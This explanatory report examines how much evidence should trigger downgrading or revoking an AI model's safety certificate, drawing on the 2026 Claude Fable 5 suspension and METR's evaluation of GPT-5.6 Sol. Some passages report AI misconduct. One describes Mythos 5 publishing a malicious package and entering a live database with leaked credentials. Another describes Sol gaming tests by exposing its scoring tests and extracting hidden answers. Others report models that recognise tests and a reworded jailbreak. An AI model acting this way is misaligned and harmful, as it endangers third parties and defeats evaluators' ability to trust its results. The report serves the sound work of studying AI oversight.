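# How much evidence should it take to downgrade or revoke an AI model's safety certification?

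## What it means to lower a model's certified safety level

A safety certificate for an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a statement by a named body, made after an evaluation, that one version of the model meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. Aircraft and electrical goods have carried certificates for decades, but frontier AI models do not yet carry them in any settled form. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Several governments and companies now want similar certificates for AI, and whoever designs them has to decide when a model should lose its certificate. This is hard because test results vary even when the model stays the same, so one bad result may mean very little or may mean that the model has become dangerous.

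There is no public record of a frontier model losing a formal safety certificate. The nearest case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had no certificate but went off the market in 2026 and later returned. Rules for revoking a certificate therefore have to draw on such near cases, research on what tests can prove, and older industries' experience with the same problem.

### Certificates, levels and how a model loses them

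ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for testing and certification terms, defines certification as "third-party attestation". This means that a body independent of the maker, and with no interest in the product as a user, states that the product has been shown to meet specified requirements. Under the standard, a maker's statement of this kind about its own product is a declaration. Most of what AI developers publish about the safety of their own models is closer to a declaration.

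In an invented example, a company sells a model called Larch. In January, a certification body tests version 2.1 and gives it grade B, on a scale from A (safest) to C, for fixing bugs in a customer's own code without access to the open internet. Grade B is Larch's certified safety level, which is the grade a named body gives a specific model version after evaluating how safe it is for a stated use. The grade does not cover version 2.2, or version 2.1 with access to the open internet.

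In May a customer reports that Larch deleted files it was told to leave alone. The body can order a suspension, a temporary and reversible withdrawal of the certificate or of access while it gathers evidence. If new tests show a moderate problem, it can downgrade Larch to a less favourable level, such as grade C, which allows the same work only if an engineer approves every change. If the tests show something worse, revocation ends the certificate, and Larch has to qualify again. Reinstatement restores a suspended or revoked level after new evidence, for example when the developer has retrained the model and an evaluator has confirmed the repair.

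### Two opposite moves with the same name

People also use "lowering a level" to mean nearly the opposite of a downgrade. Many developers grade their models by how dangerous they could be, so a higher level requires stronger safeguards. Suppose Larch's developer first gave the model a high risk level for cyberattacks, because early tests could not rule out the danger, and offered its more powerful features only to customers who had proved their identity. A year later the evidence looks better, so the developer lowers the risk level and drops the identity checks. This is a relaxation, a lowering of a model's risk level, and therefore its required safeguards, because the evidence has become more reassuring. A downgrade is a response to worse evidence and tightens the conditions of use.

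The burden of proof also falls on different parties. The certifying body normally has to show that something has gone wrong before it can withdraw a favourable grade, whereas the developer has to show that the danger is smaller than it seemed before a risk level can be relaxed. Inconclusive evidence therefore leaves the certificate or the safeguards in place, which benefits the developer in the first case and better protects the public in the second.

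It is reasonable to ask more of the developer in a relaxation because missing abilities are hard to prove. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a dangerous task proves a model can do it, while failing may only mean that the model lacked the right tools or instructions. Tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a model is able to do but not an upper bound, and a relaxation that rests on missing abilities needs something close to an upper bound.

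There is more room for dispute over whether the certifying body should bear the burden of proof when it withdraws a certificate. ISO/IEC defines the decision behind a certificate as a conclusion that fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated", and "not demonstrated" is a weaker finding than "unsafe". On this reading, the body need only find that the original proof no longer holds, and the developer must then supply a new one. Brundage and colleagues lean this way, since they want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton would place the burden on the developer from the start. Libnanews reported in *AI* that in November 2026 he called for an international authority, modelled on drug control, to which companies would submit evidence of benefits and harms before releasing a model.

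If the developer bears the whole burden of proof, a model could lose its level over a doubt that nobody has checked. Suspending the level first avoids this. A serious doubt can be enough to suspend because suspension is temporary, while revocation requires evidence, which people can collect during the suspension.

### A test score is a sample

Evaluators cannot test every request a model will receive, so they run a limited number of test attempts. The harm rate is the share of those attempts that end in an output or action scored as harmful. If Larch does something harmful in 4 of 200 attempts, its measured harm rate is 2%.

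A model's true harm rate, which evaluators would find if they could run the test indefinitely, may be higher or lower than the measured rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. For 4 harmful outcomes in 200 attempts, a standard method (Wilson's) gives a range from about 0.8% to 5%. If grade B requires a harm rate of 2% or less, this result is consistent with a true rate well below the limit and also with one more than twice the limit.

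The interval covers only chance variation within one test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. It will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but real attacks and work do not come from the set, and no interval computed from the score can account for how differently the model might perform on them.

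### The two errors and who pays for them

A body that judges models from samples will sometimes be wrong. False revocation withdraws a level from a model that still qualifies for it. The developer loses sales and reputation, and its customers lose a tool they may have built their work around. Some may switch to a model that has been tested less carefully. Missed degradation leaves a level in place after the model has stopped qualifying for it, and much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the matter. In *Safe, as They See It*, a commentary on AI certification, Brinsa (2026) recounts how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public library during a security evaluation. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a company's live database. Anthropic later wrote, "Our pre-release auditing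 did not warn us." Mythos 5 had no certificate and had not degraded, but the episode shows that outsiders are at risk when a model behaves worse than its tests suggested.

With a fixed amount of testing, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. Suppose Larch deserves grade B if its true harm rate is 2% and clearly no longer deserves it if the rate is 5%. The certifying body has to choose how many harmful outcomes will trigger revocation. The figures below for this invented case assume that each attempt has the same chance of a harmful outcome, independent of the others.

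| Revocation rule | False revocation (true rate 2%) | Missed degradation (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more harmful outcomes in 200 | 21% | 6% |
| 8 or more in 200 | 5% | 21% |
| 10 or more in 200 | under 1% | 45% |
| 26 or more in 800 | about 1% | under 1% |

Raising the trigger from six to ten nearly eliminates false revocations, but the rule then misses almost half of the degraded models. Only the last rule keeps both kinds of error low, because it uses four times as many attempts.

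Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm, however, because each run adds a small risk. If a body runs the 200-attempt test every month and revokes at the first result of eight or more, a deserving model has about a 45% chance of losing its grade within a year. One remedy is a two-of-three rule, which acts only when two of the last three evaluations fail. Another is a sequential test, which checks the evidence as it arrives and keeps its error rate no matter when it stops. Both are meant to distinguish a one-off bad result from a sustained change, meaning a difference that persists across separate occasions and evaluators on an identified model version.

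### Noise, and what makes a second opinion worth having

Evaluation noise is any difference between results that does not come from a difference between models. It has several sources, and more attempts reduce only the part due to chance.

- The choice of items matters because two sets of questions on the same danger can differ in difficulty, and even the format of a question can shift a score: Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with the order of the answer options.
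- Run-to-run randomness arises because models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same request can bring a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.
- The scorer, whether a person or another AI model, has to judge which outputs count as harmful, and two scorers can disagree about the same output.
- The harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test, can make the same model look more or less able.
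- Elicitation effort, the work that evaluators put into drawing out what a model can do, can swamp everything else: Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model, exploited 5% of one class of software flaw at first and 71% on a single attempt once other researchers had built better tools around it.

Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. For this reason, Brinsa relates, the UK's AI Security Institute would not say whether newer Anthropic models attacked less often because they behaved better or because they recognised the test.

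A second evaluation guards against these problems only if it does not repeat them. Suppose that two evaluations each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing a model that deserves its certified level. If their errors are unrelated, both will fail the model about once in 400 cases. If both rely on the same faulty scorer, they may fail together almost as often as one of them fails alone, so the second result adds almost no evidence. When counting failures, an evaluation is independent if it does not share errors with the others because its team, test items, scoring and test software are different.

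Independence has another meaning in certification, where ISO/IEC defines it as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. Two firms can both be free of a developer's control and still use the same public test set, which makes them independent in the standard's sense but not statistically. Conversely, two teams may share no methods and yet both depend on the developer for their next contract. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, said evaluators had told her they were careful because they wanted developers to let them back in. This pressure pushes every evaluator towards missing degradation, so adding more evaluators would not cancel the error. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington,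 compared the arrangement to the bond-rating business before 2008, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggested that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

### Who evaluates frontier models in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government body or private evaluator appears to issue a certificate for a particular frontier model that it could later revoke. Developers still do much of the testing internally, as Business Standard reported in November in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

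The British and American governments each have an institute that tests models from outside. The UK institute has done this for three years, but AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to "mandate requirements" for developers. Its early access to models also depends on their consent. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the institute access beforehand, according to a Financial Times report that Brinsa cites. The American body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is weaker. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The same article quotes the computer scientist Sayash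 Kapoor on a more basic problem, the lack of a standard process for testing how safely AI agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) act in the real world. For example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

OpenAI gave private evaluators a closer view in November, when it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could work covertly against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, while METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers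 worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It is useful that these assessors will publish findings, but a developer can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them, as the Associated Press observed.

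Brundage and colleagues offer the closest thing to a common scale. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, which they described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, to AAL-4, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible. The levels measure how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the model is, so a thorough audit of a dangerous model could score high.

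Governments and companies have made further promises, most of them voluntary. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, under an accord with the White House, developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and that a committee of each company's board is to review compliance by 31 January 2027. In November, six countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration that commits the companies to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither Google nor Meta signed and that enforcement remains unclear.

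California has gone furthest towards making independent testing compulsory. Its new law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that recommendations Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would make independent testing mandatory and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law. In the European Union, the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them.

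Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called in October for a certification process that would change with the technology, Brinsa reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported in September that the companies had not decided whether it would assess models itself.

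## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later because of a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the two products use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic, that model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

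### From launch to return

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut both models down for every user because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

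The government first approved Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a set of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Fable 5, the public product, did not return until Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. A certifying body could likewise reinstate a model by restricting who may use it or by changing what it will do.

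The order was an export control, and Fable 5 had no certificate to revoke. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the text at the time. The order's effect was closest to a suspension, since it was temporary and ended after new evidence arrived. However, it restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to danger because an American can misuse a model as easily as a foreigner can. Americans would have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to identify its users' nationalities.

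### What the government knew on 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which had access to Fable 5, found the jailbreak that led to the order. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to tell them about the finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026).

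Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. According to her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers worked with open-source code with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request about security but gave similar help when the researchers reworded it. They then turned its output into test scripts through a manual, multi-step process. According to Anthropic's summary, the model also wrote code in one case showing how to exploit a flaw.

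Researchers can easily check the model's answers against known and planted flaws. But these tests show much less about whether the same technique would uncover dangerous flaws that nobody has found yet, which an attacker would most want. The Amazon report was good evidence that one safeguard could fail, but weaker evidence that the failure put anyone at risk.

Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute extended a jailbreak over two more days until it sometimes let the model take several malicious steps in a row with its tools, according to a description quoted by SiliconANGLE. This sounds more serious than Amazon's result, but SiliconANGLE could not establish whether it influenced the order. The US National Security Agency had also found ways to disable some of the safeguards, according to a WIRED report summarised in AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*. That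 report appeared on 17 June, five days after the order.

To replicate Amazon's result, a second team would have needed to repeat the same technique on the same version of Fable 5 and count how often it worked. No public account describes anyone doing this before the Commerce Department acted. Finding a different weakness does not replicate the result. It confirms only that the safeguards are imperfect, which Anthropic had already conceded at launch.

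In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Hours are a crude measure of testing, since they do not show how many different techniques the testers tried. Amazon's finding did not contradict the earlier results, because a model can resist every universal attack and still be vulnerable to a narrow one.

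Anthropic had little chance to answer the evidence. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and by the evening of 12 June the government had described the problem to the company only verbally. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order. It is sensible to keep a working jailbreak secret from the public, but the developer cannot repair or dispute a fault without knowing what it is. A certifying body that suspends a model should tell the developer what it found, in which version of the model, and what evidence would end the suspension.

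### The case for acting first

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's fullest public defence. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had identified the jailbreak. He said that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Sacks also said he hoped Anthropic would fix the jailbreak so that Fable 5 could return as soon as possible.

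People close to Anthropic give a different account. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that one of them told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. It also reports that Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Officials may have asked for a fix without making clear what would happen if Anthropic refused, but no published record of the calls shows whether they did.

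The better argument for acting quickly is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would give the public abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. WIRED reported that the administration feared this in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. That fear would also explain why an official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, even though people can jailbreak those too. A government can reverse a suspension within weeks, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. If officials believed that Amazon had found part of a larger weakness, they had reason to act before anyone had measured its extent.

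Suspending a model can also do harm. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They warned that the order took the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models with freely downloadable weights were only months behind. Moussouris, one of the signatories, argued in a post that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. If she is right, some flaws went unfixed each week that the model was unavailable.

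Officials also had complaints unrelated to the jailbreak. An executive order of 2 June had called for voluntary government oversight of new models, and Anthropic released Fable 5 before the creation of the clearinghouse that might have approved it. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," one official told Axios. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes another person who called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". A developer's failure to cooperate may deserve a penalty, but it is not evidence about how the model behaves. When a regulator acts on both grounds, outsiders cannot tell how strong the safety evidence had to be.

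### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic's first argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The company ran the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Moussouris reached a similar view of the report, telling Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the research had found.

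The comparison shows that Amazon's finding does not breach a certificate stating only that a model adds no danger beyond what is already available. The finding might still breach a certificate stating that the safeguards will block a particular kind of request, even if the output was harmless. Anthropic calls the case borderline because it had deliberately set its safeguards to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, a jailbreak can get past the safeguards without reaching anything dangerous, as Anthropic says Amazon's technique did.

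That explanation accounts less well for the exploit code. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of uses that classified simple bug-fixing as benign, finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk, and exploit development as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should block. Moussouris regarded the scripts as tests of repairs, which is defensive work, but a stricter reader could call them exploits. A certificate that doesn't clearly separate defensive testing from exploit development would lead to the same argument after every jailbreak.

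Second, Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so the government's standard, under which one such jailbreak is enough to recall a model, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

This second argument is stronger. According to WIRED, the administration wanted Fable 5 kept offline until Anthropic could show that nobody could bypass its safeguards. No developer is known to have met that standard, and repeated testing makes it harder to meet. But the argument counts only against a rule that treats all jailbreaks alike. A single jailbreak that reliably unlocked expert-level attacks would still justify immediate suspension.

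### What the new classifier showed

The government lifted its controls without proof that Fable 5 was impossible to jailbreak. By then Anthropic could offer a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. The company worked closely with the government to train it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead.

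Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure is reassuring about that technique, but Anthropic did not publish enough information for readers to judge the figure.

Anthropic did not report the number of attempts. If one of 200 attempts got through, the block rate would be 99.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the share getting through would run from about 0.1% to 2.8%. If 50 of 10,000 got through, the block rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 0.4% to 0.7%. Anthropic also did not explain which attempts it counted. Repeating Amazon's exact wording is an easy test for a classifier just trained on it, while rewording the request and applying it to unfamiliar code would be a much harder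 test.

The company also did not say who measured the block rate. If its own engineers both built the classifier and scored the test, the result is useful but is not an independent evaluation. Even if the 99% figure is accurate, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success. Monitoring could catch such a person before they succeeded, so the block rate alone is not enough to judge how safe the whole system is.

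The most important gap concerns techniques other than Amazon's. A patch can close one route and leave a similar one open, so a re-test should include attacks that the engineers did not see while building the patch. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, may have tried some. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment is valuable because CAISI did not build the classifier, but it is public only in Anthropic's words, with no description of CAISI's methods. It also does not show how much better the new safeguards are than the old ones.

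Four weeks after the return, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published independent test results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It had combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for xAI's Grok 4.5. This supports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are strong by industry standards. The results do not show whether the repair worked, because a narrow technique like Amazon's would not have counted as a universal jailbreak.

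Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so blocked requests now go to a model that can do much the same work. The classifier made Fable 5 more consistent with its own rules, but it probably did little to reduce what an attacker could get from AI models in general.

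### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

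Capability gain is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, if misuse would have severe consequences. The score falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. By Anthropic's account, other models could do what the Amazon report described, so that finding would be CJS-0.

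Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero. Amazon's technique worked on several, so it would score somewhat higher.

Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. The manual process Moussouris described would suggest a low score. A jailbreak that works on the first prompt for someone with no special skill would score high.

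Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Scores range from zero for a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential to full marks for one that is already public. The score for Amazon's technique would have risen from zero towards full marks within days as news reports described it, even though the model had not changed.

The total sets a minimum level, which evaluators may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, when one output is dangerous enough by itself, when no quick fix exists, or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another. The rule against lowering the level protects against a developer playing down a serious finding, although a developer could still do so earlier by scoring the capability gain as zero.

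Because that first score depends on the alternatives, the same behaviour can receive different ratings at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have received a serious rating for finding the flaw before any other tool could. A model that finds it today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. This is a reasonable way to decide which repair is most urgent, but it is awkward for certification. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model receive less serious ratings, even though the world has become more dangerous. A certifying body would need a fixed limit as well as a relative one.

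In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its aim as a common method for measuring attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. It rates four qualities from zero to three, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the two ends of each range:

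| Criterion | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Close to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work |
| Ease of deployment | Skilled people must steer it | A novice can run an automated task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

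Capability gain again dominates, setting both a floor and a ceiling for the other ratings. A jailbreak rated zero can still do harm, but ordinary security practices should deal with it. Tom's Hardware noticed the strong resemblance to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the new version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

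Anthropic has promised to start preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, and it now runs a public reporting channel for Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. But Anthropic's draft sets no severity level at which a model should be pulled from the market, so a government that received another report like Amazon's would still have to decide for itself whether to withdraw the model.

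## GPT-5.6 Sol: how far one model's measured ability can vary

A certifying body that wants to withdraw a level because of a measurement has to compare that measurement with a limit, but the measurement can depend more on the evaluators' choices than on the model. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, measured the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got estimates of 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours from a single set of test runs. These estimates describe what the model can do, not how often it does harm, but measured harm rates can have the same problems.

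### What the 50% time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person.

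METR's test suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and estimates the time for the rest. The model then tries each task several times, typically six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

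Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is one half), and β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed on 80% of attempts at tasks of about 2.8 hours and 20% at tasks of about 45 hours.

The curve doesn't show the large differences in results between tasks of the same length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's older model GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the test would mostly add information about the tasks with mixed results.

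### Three ways to score cheating

In METR's tests, a model cheats when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would later score it, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

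| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Estimate against a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Above |

If a certificate required a horizon below 24 hours, Sol would keep it under METR's usual method and lose it under either of the others, even though the model and its answers were the same each time. METR gives intervals for two of the three methods, and both include 24 hours, so a decision based on the intervals would depend on the certifying body's rule. A body that revokes only when the whole interval is above 24 hours would leave the certificate in place in both cases, while one that requires the whole interval to be below 24 hours would revoke it in both.

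None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, when it may only have taken an easier route. Counting it as a success treats finding a hidden answer as equal to many hours of engineering. Discarding the attempts is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

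The cheating matters for a safety certificate regardless of the time horizon, because a model that breaks a test's rules to get a better score might break a customer's rules too. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI had found and reported incidents through its monitoring. But METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had learned to hide its faults.

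METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, and METR considers all values above 16 hours unreliable. The upper bound of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is therefore an extrapolation far beyond any task the model attempted. To judge whether Sol was dangerously capable, METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

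That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on evidence from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A certifying body in METR's position would do better to decide before testing how to treat cheating, and to allow for a test that might yield no usable measurement.

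### Corrections to the analysis

An estimate can also change without a new test. In March, METR (2026) found a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The calculation included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and gave strong models longer 50% horizons than their results justified. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% correction would reduce a 28-hour horizon to about 22 hours, taking it below a 24-hour limit.

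Defensible choices about which tasks to include can change a result even more than mistakes can. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the model is simply good at a handful of them, mostly open-ended problems in AI research, and that a few tasks can change the result a lot.

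A developer could fix a real weakness in its model and see the model's estimated horizon fall. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures at easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which pushed the curve's halfway point towards longer tasks.

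METR also has to estimate how hard its tasks are. By its analysis, 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and a frontier model's horizon depends largely on those long tasks.

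### The harness

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, shows how much the software around a model, called a harness, can affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules, and a model is scored by comparing how many actions it needs with how many a person needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

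The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, which is how OpenAI designed its models to work. The best score with each harness came from a different reasoning setting, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%.

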